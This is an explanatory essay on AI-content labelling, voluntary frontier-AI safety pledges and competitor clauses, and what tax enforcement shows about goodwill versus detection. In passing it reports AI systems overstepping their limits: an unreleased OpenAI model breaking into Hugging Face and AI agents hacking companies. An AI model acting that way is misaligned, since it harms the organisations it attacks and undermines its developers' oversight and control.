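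Nobody tried to hide the content's AI origin in these tests. Many of the failures came from mismatched formats, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Google and OpenAI put their marks in C2PA records, and Meta used ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn read only C2PA, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's more complex version of C2PA. Each platform therefore recognised the marks of two of the three companies, which fits their scores of 67%.

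On 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU rules began, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools. Fifteen had marks that freely available software could detect.

| Test | Uploads | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 33% overall |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on the same platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |
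| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 61% overall: Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

Instagram's improvement is large, but it is unclear how much of it is due to the law. The September test used more tools and far fewer files, all from a single account. Article 50 does not require platforms to read marks, and the deadline for older AI tools was still ten weeks away, though companies may have acted early because they knew it was coming.

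Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as threats to elections. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, but does not make them compulsory.

Some countries require platforms themselves to label AI content. India has done so since February 2026, according to Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026).

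China's rules, in force since September 2025, require AI tools to add a mark to the metadata and, for content that could mislead people, a visible label. Platforms must check for the metadata mark. If it is missing but they find other signs of AI, they must label the post as suspected AI content. A user can ask for a file without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. These records could help the authorities trace someone who later passes the file off as real. The tests by Indicator and by Rijsbosch and colleagues did not include Chinese platforms such as Douyin and WeChat, so they provide no evidence on whether companies in China comply.

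Even when a platform recognises AI content, viewers may not see the label. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* that Instagram's AI labels did not appear on its website in June 2025. Instagram has since fixed this, but in August 2026 about 40% of its AI labels were still visible only to people who opened the post's description.

Viewers can also misread a label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes earlier research in which people understood "AI generated" as describing how the content was made, but took "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean it was intentionally misleading. A label that gives only an image's origin leaves viewers to judge whether the image is deceptive.

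### Deepfakes in real feeds

Test uploads are the easy case because the testers leave the marks in place, so Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined what people actually post. In late August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts by searching the four platforms for risky topics, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and for AI terms, such as "madewithai". They inspected a random sample of 500 posts and identified 75 deepfakes, using the European Commission's guidelines on the legal definition.

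The searches on risky topics produced 43 of these deepfakes, including fabricated war footage and fake scenes with politicians. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. Across all the deepfakes with available figures, the median number of views was 160,000.

Labels were much more common on posts found by searching for AI terms. People who tag a video "madewithai" are already saying they used AI, so we would expect this pattern if labels mainly reach people who are willing to disclose it. The platforms may also use such tags to detect AI content, which would produce the same pattern.

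The labelling rate for content that is meant to deceive could well be lower than 33%, because its makers have more reason to avoid a label. The legal definition ignores intent, so the 43 deepfakes behind that figure may include jokes that nobody expected viewers to believe. Rijsbosch and colleagues may also have missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted a post as AI only if they could see clear signs of it. Platforms had labelled five posts in which the researchers found no such signs. Unless the platforms were wrong, automatic marks can expose some fakes that careful viewers miss.

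People who are not trying to deceive anyone can also have a reason to avoid labels. AI labels on advertisements reduced clicks by 31.5% in a New York University study, as Rijo (2026) reports in *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study*. In the earlier formula, an advertiser's *g* is above zero, so the advertiser will label consistently only if *k* is higher.

Platforms have done little to raise *k*. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only a few platforms do more than add the missing label when a user breaks their disclosure rules.

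On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it will stop recommending users who do not label realistic AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). This is a serious penalty for someone who makes a living from Instagram. But it applies only when Instagram detects the AI content, so it will mostly affect people who used a mainstream tool and left in the marks that identify its output as AI-generated. Instagram also admits that its systems will make mistakes, and lets creators ask for a review.

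### What a missing label seems to mean

Labelling harmless AI content could make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 images. Of these, 300 are AI-generated, including 50 that are meant to deceive. Platforms label 240 of the 250 harmless AI images and none of the deceptive ones.

That leaves 760 unlabelled images, 60 of them from AI. The AI share of unlabelled images has fallen from 30% to about 8%, so viewers would be right to think that an unlabelled image is probably not AI. But all 50 deceptive images remain unlabelled, and their share has risen from 5% to 6.6%, so viewers who trust unlabelled images more than before are mistaken. This is *false assurance*, the unearned trust that a rule creates in what it does not cover.

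The example assumes labels miss every deceptive image. If they caught 13 of the 50, the deceptive share of unlabelled images would be just below the original 5%. Labelling lowers that share whenever it reaches a larger proportion of deceptive images than of all images. If labels reached a third of deceptive images, as they did for the deepfakes on risky topics, unlabelled images would be slightly less likely to be deceptive than before labelling.

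*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand, 2020) tested whether people trust unlabelled content more when other content is labelled. In an online study of 5,271 people, some participants saw fact-checkers' warnings on some of the false news headlines they were shown. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those headlines, but the same participants found the false headlines without warnings more believable than a control group did. They seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the story.

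*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI labels had a similar effect to fact-checkers' warnings, even though the labels describe only the origin of an image and don't dispute the truth of a claim. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but participants became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, which had no label. They also became more sceptical of true claims when the accompanying image had an AI label.

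The review of earlier research by Rijsbosch and colleagues also includes evidence that labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that is unlabeled. This evidence is the closest match to the case of the 50 deceptive images in the example.

Other experiments suggest that people often give little weight to AI labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The argument was about equally persuasive whether participants thought an AI or a human expert had written it, or had no information about the author. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made an article seem less accurate to a representative British sample but had few wider effects.

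If people barely react to a label, they might not react much to its absence either. But neither experiment tested how people react to a missing label, because each compared people who saw a label with people who did not. The implied truth effect appears when the same person sees labelled and unlabelled content together, as in a social media feed.

The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. It is a reason to worry about labelling only harmless AI content, but it does not show that labels do more harm than good overall.

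### Marking authentic photos

Another approach is to mark authentic content. A newspaper wants readers to trust its photos, so it has reason to sign them and keep the signatures intact. This can work even if deceivers never label anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues consider signed metadata mainly useful for verifying that content is authentic, because it is easy to strip from a fake.

Pennycook and colleagues found support for this idea in a second experiment, with 1,568 participants. When they also marked some true headlines as verified, the implied truth effect disappeared and slightly reversed. Participants could no longer assume that a headline without a warning had passed a check, because headlines that had passed were now marked too.

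In the example of the 1,000 images, the benefit depends on how many of the 700 real photos have a signature:

| What has a label or signature | Images with neither | AI share of these | Deceptive share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 30% | 5% |
| 240 harmless AI images | 760 | 8% | 7% |
| The same 240, plus 50 real photos | 710 | 8% | 7% |
| The same 240, plus 500 real photos | 260 | 23% | 19% |

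Signing 50 photos changes almost nothing, but when 500 are signed, nearly one in five of the remaining images is deceptive. Viewers then have good reason to be careful with any image that has neither a label nor a signature.

But 200 of those 260 images are real photos, and their owners would come under suspicion too. Some have older phones that don't sign photos. Others may have removed the metadata for their own safety. For example, a witness who films police violence may not want the file to reveal when and where it was recorded. A missing signature wouldn't mean much until signing became common, and even then, treating it as suspicious would be unfair to some honest people.

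A signature also does not prove that a photo shows what its caption claims. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA provides information about a file's history, not proof of authenticity. A signed photo of a flood from five years ago is still misleading if someone posts it as yesterday's news. The record may reveal the date, but only if the platform preserves the record and the viewer checks it.

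Platforms would therefore have to stop stripping this information, and cameras and phones would have to add it. California is moving in this direction with its AI Transparency Act, which will extend to large online platforms and device makers in stages during 2027 and 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

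## Can a rule for the willing be worse than no rule?

Critics argue that voluntary AI rules can do worse than waste effort. They say restraint puts the companies that practise it at a disadvantage, so careful developers either fall behind or give it up. They also say a voluntary rule takes the place of a binding one. If either argument is right, the public could be worse off than if nobody had promised anything, even without the false assurance that labels can create.

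### Why it is hard to be careful alone

Wildeford describes competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two developers each choose between testing a model carefully and rushing it out. One developer's payoffs might look like this:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
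| Developer rushes | 4 | 1 |

A developer scores one point more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and score 1, although each would score 3 if both were careful. If one developer promises to be careful no matter what, its rival can rush and score 4, leaving the careful developer with 0.

Companies do abandon promises under this kind of pressure. After employees protested in 2018, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. The promise had lasted about seven years, longer than any of today's frontier safety policies has existed.

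A developer can give its rival a reason to be careful by promising to be careful only as long as the rival is. The rival then gets 3 if it is careful and 1 if it is not. Similarly, in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, the threat to abandon the treaty keeps both countries to it. So a clause that releases a company when its rivals are careless is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. But it helps only if the companies can observe each other's conduct, and it gives no protection against an outsider that will rush anyway.

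### The competitor clauses

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

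OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still judged its newest model by the existing framework and linked to the 2025 announcement.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that it might adopt them only if other developers did too. This condition is looser than OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a rival has released something dangerous.

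Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had already created a similar danger. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause. The new version lists the steps Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately makes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

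Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
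| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards when a rival is careless. Anthropic's commitments require it to do more when its rivals are careful or far behind. But if a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. This may well be the most likely case. OpenAI matched the hacking ability of Mythos Preview within a month, so clear leads could be rare and short.

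Anthropic says it made the change because, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators step in.

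Outsiders disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. GovAI, a research institute, first reacted rather negatively, but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. If that opinion spreads, *k* falls for every developer, because a company loses little reputation by breaking a promise that nobody believed.

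### When is a careless rival a good excuse?

The argument for weakening safeguards is about marginal risk, the danger that one more unsafe model adds. If a rival has already released an open-weight model that can help people build a weapon, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. But the harms from fraud and deepfakes add up, so another careless provider usually means more victims. OpenAI's third condition should therefore rule out using the clause for most such harms, though OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

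A clause like OpenAI's could also let one careless outsider lower safeguards across the industry. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, and four careful developers are at 80 when an outsider releases a dangerous model at 30. All four could drop to 31 and still truthfully call themselves more protective than the outsider. Only the condition on overall risk could stop them, and each might reason that its own contribution to that risk was too small to matter.

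The EU's AI Office discussed marginal-risk clauses with signatories of its general-purpose code on 17 July 2026. Uuk reports that the office said a company could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards. There is plenty of room to argue about what counts as "exceptional". Still, a company that previously made this decision on its own may now have to justify relying on its clause to an authority that can fine it.

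Restraint is possible despite competition. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 30 November 2026 that it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to improve safety and security, and that this had hurt it competitively. The only evidence for the pause is the company's own account.

In the same post, OpenAI's leaders asked AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not specify the first limit or what evidence a developer would need to pass it. OpenAI does not expect companies to manage this alone, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for both collective action by developers and government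 measures that change their incentives.

### Can a pledge take the place of a law?

A well-known economic model, from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), supports the second charge. In the model, the public can obtain regulation only by informing itself, organising and lobbying. Companies first choose how much to restrain themselves, and the public then decides whether a campaign for a law is still worth the effort.

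Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign to win it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily offer a weaker rule worth slightly more than 6, the public does better to accept it and skip the campaign. The companies also avoid the stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues show that under certain conditions both sides gain.

They also looked for signs of this behaviour in American data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Toxic releases fell more where membership was higher. This fits the model, although places with many conservationists may differ from others in ways that also reduce pollution.

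This good result depends on the public knowing what the pledge is worth. If people believe it is worth 6 when it is really worth 1, they give up a net gain of 6 and get 1. Vague wording and a lack of outside checks make this mistake more likely. Once campaigners have organised and legislators have drafted a bill, the remaining cost of winning the law might be only 1, and a pledge would have to be worth 9 to stop them. Companies can therefore prevent the law with a smaller pledge if they make it early.

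To test whether people respond this way, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2019) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, the groups that might demand or write environmental rules. Learning about fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

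These experiments were about pollution, and they measured what people said they wanted rather than which laws passed. But they are good evidence that a modest programme can reduce demand for a law, even among activists and officials, who might be expected to recognise its limits.

A pledge that makes a law less likely can still be worth having. Say a law would prevent 40 units of harm and a pledge prevents 4 for as long as there is no law. If the law has a 50% chance without the pledge, the expected benefit is 20. With the pledge, and a chance *p* of the law, it is

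40*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which drops below 20 when *p* is less than about 44%. In this case a fall of six percentage points in the law's chances is enough to make the pledge harmful. But if the law had less than a 10% chance to begin with, the pledge is better than nothing even if it kills the law completely. A critic of a particular pledge therefore needs to show that a much stronger law had a realistic chance.

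### Did the 2026 accord stop a Senate bill?

The White House accord looks like a textbook case. On 29 September 2026, the day the six companies signed it, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz objected and the request failed, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, criticises the accord for letting the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

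But unanimous consent fails if a single senator objects, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the bill had. Another AI bill had failed under the same procedure about two weeks earlier, before the accord existed. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) identifies it as Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. Cruz was also negotiating a separate AI safety bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, which gave him a possible reason to object unrelated to the accord.

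Those negotiations had stalled before the companies signed anything. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Early on the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the election.

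According to Stan, Mark Zuckerberg's idea for the accord came out of a state dinner the week before the signing. The window had nearly closed by then, so the accord is very unlikely to have caused the delay. The companies may have weakened the bill in other ways, such as by lobbying, but the order of events is not evidence of that.

The accord could still delay the bill. Cruz suggested a committee might take it up in the session after the election, and senators who oppose it could now cite the accord as a reason to wait. The best evidence of this effect would be a senator who supported a bill in early September and later withdrew support, citing the accord.

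The pledges of 2023 and 2024 did not remove the demand for binding rules. California, New York and Illinois later passed laws on frontier AI. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers behind the strongest state laws described recent incidents, including AI agents hacking companies, as a "warning shot". Still, the laws might have been stricter or come sooner without the pledges.

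A bigger risk is that a federal law could replace these state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, discusses a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell and argues that any federal law should override state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. A strong national law could be better for everyone. But if Congress replaced the state laws with little more than the accord's terms, a voluntary rule would have helped weaken duties that already bind developers.

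### Do large companies write rules that hurt small ones?

The obvious worry is capture, in which the companies a rule is supposed to restrain shape it to suit themselves. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped Zuckerberg shape the accord and gather support for it. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law in June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through that blueprint provision by provision.

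Fixed costs are the simplest way for a rule to burden small companies more than large ones. An outside audit that costs $2 million takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The large company may already have an auditor, in which case the rule costs it nothing extra. A rule can therefore require little change from the companies that wrote it and still be a heavy burden on their smaller rivals. Critics can then complain, without contradicting themselves, that the rule demands too little and that it shuts out competition.

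The accord is weak evidence of capture so far. It places no duties on companies that have not signed, and Microsoft and Amazon stayed out. The risk of capture would grow if the accord's terms became a condition of government contracts or part of a law that covers everyone.

Lawmakers can limit the damage by exempting small developers. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Even Anthropic, which would gain from burdening small rivals, recommends in its policy that whoever decides which developers must justify their models' safety try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. But an exemption based on size can also exempt a small company that releases a dangerous model. If the smaller rivals are the careless ones, raising their costs is part of the rule's purpose.

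### The case for voluntary rules

Supporters of voluntary rules can accept much of this and still think pledges are useful, partly because they are quick to make. The accord went from a dinner conversation to signatures in about a week, while the Senate talks had produced no bill by the end of September. A pledge can cover the months or years it takes to pass a law, and the arithmetic above suggests that a pledge is unlikely to do harm in a period when no law was going to pass.

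Pledges also let companies and governments find out what works. Wildeford argues that good rules are hard to write in advance for harms that nobody understands well, and cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. Full reviews under that law sometimes take more than four or five years, and they have delayed clean energy projects. If the accord's signatories let auditors in during 2027, lawmakers will learn whether outsiders can assess a frontier developer's controls, and at what cost, before they require anyone else to be audited.

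The libertarian case relies heavily on this point. Londono has warned that rigid rules could "smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits, and later welcomed the accord on behalf of the Cato Institute as a path towards self-regulation. But even as a supporter of the accord, Londono thinks a federal law could help consumers and industry if it replaced the state laws.

Asking companies to sign also makes them take a public position. As with the monetary treaty von Stein studied, the list of signatories can be informative even if signing doesn't change anyone's behavior. But one refusal proves little, so a regulator should respond by asking the company what it objects to.

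Finally, pledges give lawmakers something to copy. GovAI says the companies' safety frameworks provided a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This is the strongest reply to the argument that voluntary rules forestall binding ones, because in these cases the voluntary rules seem to have made binding rules easier to write. It also makes Anthropic's revision more important, since a company that weakens its policy may also weaken a model for future laws.

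These arguments don't show that governments should rely on pledges for long. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, accepts that most AI developers are responsible and cooperative, but calls voluntary review "not a durable solution" and recommends that the government vet frontier models before release. Wildeford defends pledges as a first step but also worries about waiting. A dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law. Legislators could learn from that failure because it was local, but the worst AI accidents might not be local.

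## What does tax collection show about goodwill and detection?

Pledges and badly enforced laws both depend on goodwill. Tax is a good place to study how much compliance goodwill produces, because the law sets what each person owes and researchers can sometimes find out whether they paid it.

*Income Tax Evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972) treats evasion as a gamble. In a common version of the model, a taxpayer who hides enough income to save $1 of tax keeps the dollar unless an audit uncovers it. The chance of an audit is *p*. A taxpayer who is caught must pay the dollar plus a penalty of θ times the tax evaded. Evading $1 therefore costs *p*(1 + θ) on average, and a taxpayer who is indifferent to risk will evade whenever

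*p*(1 + θ) < 1.

If the chance of an audit *p* is 1% and the penalty θ is 20% of the unpaid tax, evading a dollar of tax costs 1.2 cents on average, so we would expect everyone to evade. With that penalty, the chance of an audit would have to exceed 83% before evading cost more than paying. Risk-averse people would hide less, but they would still hide some, because a small bet at these odds is worth taking. Yet Americans pay about 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time.

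In the earlier formula, *g* is the dollar saved and *k* is *p*(1 + θ). Either many people have a negative *g*, because they want to pay or would feel bad about cheating, or the real chance of detection is far higher than the audit rate.

### Why wages are hard to hide

For most income, the audit rate is a poor guide to the chance of getting caught. Employers tell the tax authority what they paid each worker, and a computer compares that figure with the worker's tax return. This is *third-party reporting*, in which the enforcer gets information about an actor from someone else. The tax office will probably contact a nurse who leaves out half a year's salary, even if no auditor opens the file, but it probably won't contact a plumber who leaves out cash received from a householder.

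Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied tax evasion among more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. Auditors found that people had evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported, but on roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayers themselves reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was about 2%.

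This difference could partly reflect who earns each kind of income, since someone who wants to cheat may prefer to be self-employed. To address that problem, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected taxpayers in the next stage of the experiment. Recipients declared more self-reported income, but the letters had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was almost nothing left to correct. Whether a person had any self-reported income also explained much more of who evaded than personal traits such as age, sex and church membership, which explained very little.

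The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) finds a similar pattern. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, gives the two extremes, and GAO's *Tax Gap*, from the US Congress's audit office, covers the steps between them:

| Who tells the IRS about the income | Examples | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| The employer, which also withholds the tax | Wages and salaries | 1% |
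| Third parties report most of it | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% |
| Third parties report some of it | Capital gains | 15% |
| Almost nobody except the taxpayer | Sole traders' earnings, farm income, rents | 55% |

Employers deduct tax from wages before workers receive the money, so information alone does not explain the 1%. The IRS notes that compliance is higher with third-party reporting and higher still with withholding. The fall from 55% to 6% involves little withholding, so it is better evidence of the value of information, although different people earn these kinds of income.

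The rates come from audits of tax returns for 2014 to 2016. The IRS used them to project a gap of $696 billion between the tax Americans owed for 2022 and what they paid on time. Returns that understated the tax accounted for $539 billion of that gap. An update due in autumn 2025 is late, so these are still the latest figures. They probably miss some evasion, because auditors can't find every cash payment.

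### A church tax that nobody enforced

The Danish and American figures don't show how many people would pay if nobody checked. *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016) studies a tax that makes it possible to find out. Protestants in part of Bavaria must pay their local church between €5 and €100 a year, depending on income. The church has the right to check members' payments against state tax records, but it had never done so. The researchers were able to make that comparison, so they knew what each person owed.

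J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany* summarises the results for 35,603 people. Without enforcement, 21% paid at least what they owed. Of the 79% who paid less, 92% paid nothing.

The 21% who paid are a rare direct measure of how many actors are cooperative. They complied when *k* was zero, so their *g* was zero or less. A few might have paid because they wrongly expected an audit, but when the church told some members that it would not check, their payments barely changed.

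The rule had some effect even on this group. In a 2014 draft, Dwenger and colleagues reported that more than half of them paid exactly the amount due, and the rest paid more. People who only wanted to support their parish would have had no reason to choose the exact legal amount, so the researchers concluded that many felt a duty to obey the law. An unenforced law can therefore influence how much willing people do, even if it doesn't change what most others do.

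The church then sent different letters to randomly chosen members, some announcing that it would audit 10%, 20% or 50% of recipients. People who had underpaid the year before were almost 30% more likely to increase their payments if they received one of these threats. Those who had already paid in full did not change their payments significantly. This matches the prediction that enforcement works on people who are neither already willing to comply nor determined not to.

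But underpayers had withheld about 96% of what they owed before the experiment, and the threats reduced that share by only about 3%. The size of the announced risk made little difference. Members may have doubted a single letter from a church that had never audited anyone, and many may have thought the sums too small to be worth the effort. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a new threat better than that of an established audit system.

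One version of the letter threatened a 50% chance of an audit for anyone who paid €10 or less, and none for anyone who paid more. Payments clustered just above €10, even among people who owed more. Making the letter shorter and clearer reduced the unpaid share about as much as the audit threats did. So some people who seemed unwilling to pay were confused or inattentive, which is a reason to fix the vague wording of AI pledges before concluding that companies won't keep them.

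The church offered some members a reward, either a chance to be thanked in a local newspaper or a chance to win a cash prize. Those who already gave more than they owed gave even more, but underpayers became less likely to increase their payments. The researchers suggest that the offer made a compulsory tax look voluntary. Governments that publicly praise companies for meeting a legal duty could make the same mistake.

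The threats, by contrast, did not discourage the people who were already paying. This is some evidence that enforcement does not destroy goodwill, although the threat of a church audit is much milder than an investigation of a company.

Church members are also very different from firms. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) sent letters about payroll tax to small firms in a middle-income country. Some letters announced an audit chance of 1%, 10%, 40% or 60%, and others made a moral appeal. The moral appeals raised payments, although they had done little in Bavaria. Letters announcing a high audit chance raised 50% more additional revenue than the appeals did. For firms like these, goodwill and detection both seem to matter, and detection seems to matter more.

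### How tax havens stopped being safe

Third-party reporting used to stop at the border. French banks automatically reported their customers' investment income to the French tax authority, but Swiss banks did not. A French saver with a Swiss account was therefore in much the same position as the plumber paid in cash.

In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies declared that "the era of bank secrecy is over" and threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on sharing information. Every haven agreed within five days, and together they signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

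Under the treaties, a government could request information only about a named taxpayer it already had good reason to suspect. From 2006 to 2010, the United States made 894 requests under more than 80 tax treaties. One Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned one of those clients, the United States would have asked about fewer than 5% of them in five years.

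Havens could also reach the threshold of 12 treaties easily without conceding much. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did not help the countries losing tax. This resembles the behavior of the church members who paid just over €10, since actors who dislike a rule often do just enough to meet its threshold.

*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) used confidential data to track deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. A treaty between, say, France and Switzerland reduced French deposits in Switzerland by about 11%. French deposits then rose in havens that had no treaty with France. Two years after the crackdown began, havens held as much money in total as before, but deposits had shifted from havens with many treaties to those with few.

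This leakage rewarded the havens that cooperated least. For example, in recorded conversations, one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussed moving $160 million from undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money returned to France only after the recordings became public.

The deposit data are limited because they include companies' money and because some people held accounts through shell companies that hid where they lived. Johannesen and Zucman also could not rule out that some savers left their money abroad and began to declare it, though they found no sign of this among Europeans with Swiss accounts.

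The United States put pressure on foreign banks through the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which it passed in 2010 and began to apply in 2014. The law requires the banks to identify their American customers and report those customers' accounts. A bank that refuses can lose 30% of certain payments from the United States, such as interest on American bonds. The threat works on a bank that has never agreed to help the IRS, as long as it wants to do business in American markets.

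Other countries then built a shared system, the Common Reporting Standard, which they announced in 2014 and began to use in 2017. It works in four steps:

1. A bank finds out where each customer lives for tax purposes.
2. It reports foreign customers' accounts to its own country's tax authority.
3. That authority automatically sends the information to each customer's home country.
4. The home country compares it with the customer's tax return.

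No one has to suspect the customer first. More than 100 countries and territories now take part, so a saver has far fewer places to move the money. Johannesen and Zucman had recommended a similar "big bang" agreement instead of signing treaties one at a time.

The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore tax evasion shrank by a factor of about three in ten years, thanks to automatic exchange of information. Before 2013, households held wealth worth about 10% of world GDP in tax havens, much of it undeclared, according to The Wire's *New Report Calls for Global Minimum Tax on Billionaires*. About a quarter of offshore wealth now goes untaxed. The EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) reports that automatic exchange may have closed up to 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap.

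Leaked bank files and criminal cases against Swiss banks also made hiding money riskier in the same decade and may have caused some of this fall. The 70% figure is also the top of a range, but the contrast with 2009 is still large. In *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, Boas, Collin and colleagues used reports from 26 countries and found that cross-border wealth is still concentrated in havens. Automatic exchange can reduce evasion without bringing the money home, so counting deposits alone would miss much of its effect.

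Most of the remaining gaps occur where a step in the chain fails. According to a German study described in CIJ Europe's *Common reporting standard helps curb tax evasion*, banks often cannot tell who really owns an account in a company's name. Real estate offers another way to hide wealth. Social Europe's *Global tax evasion* adds that some offshore institutions do not comply, and that the information is useful only if the home country acts on it.

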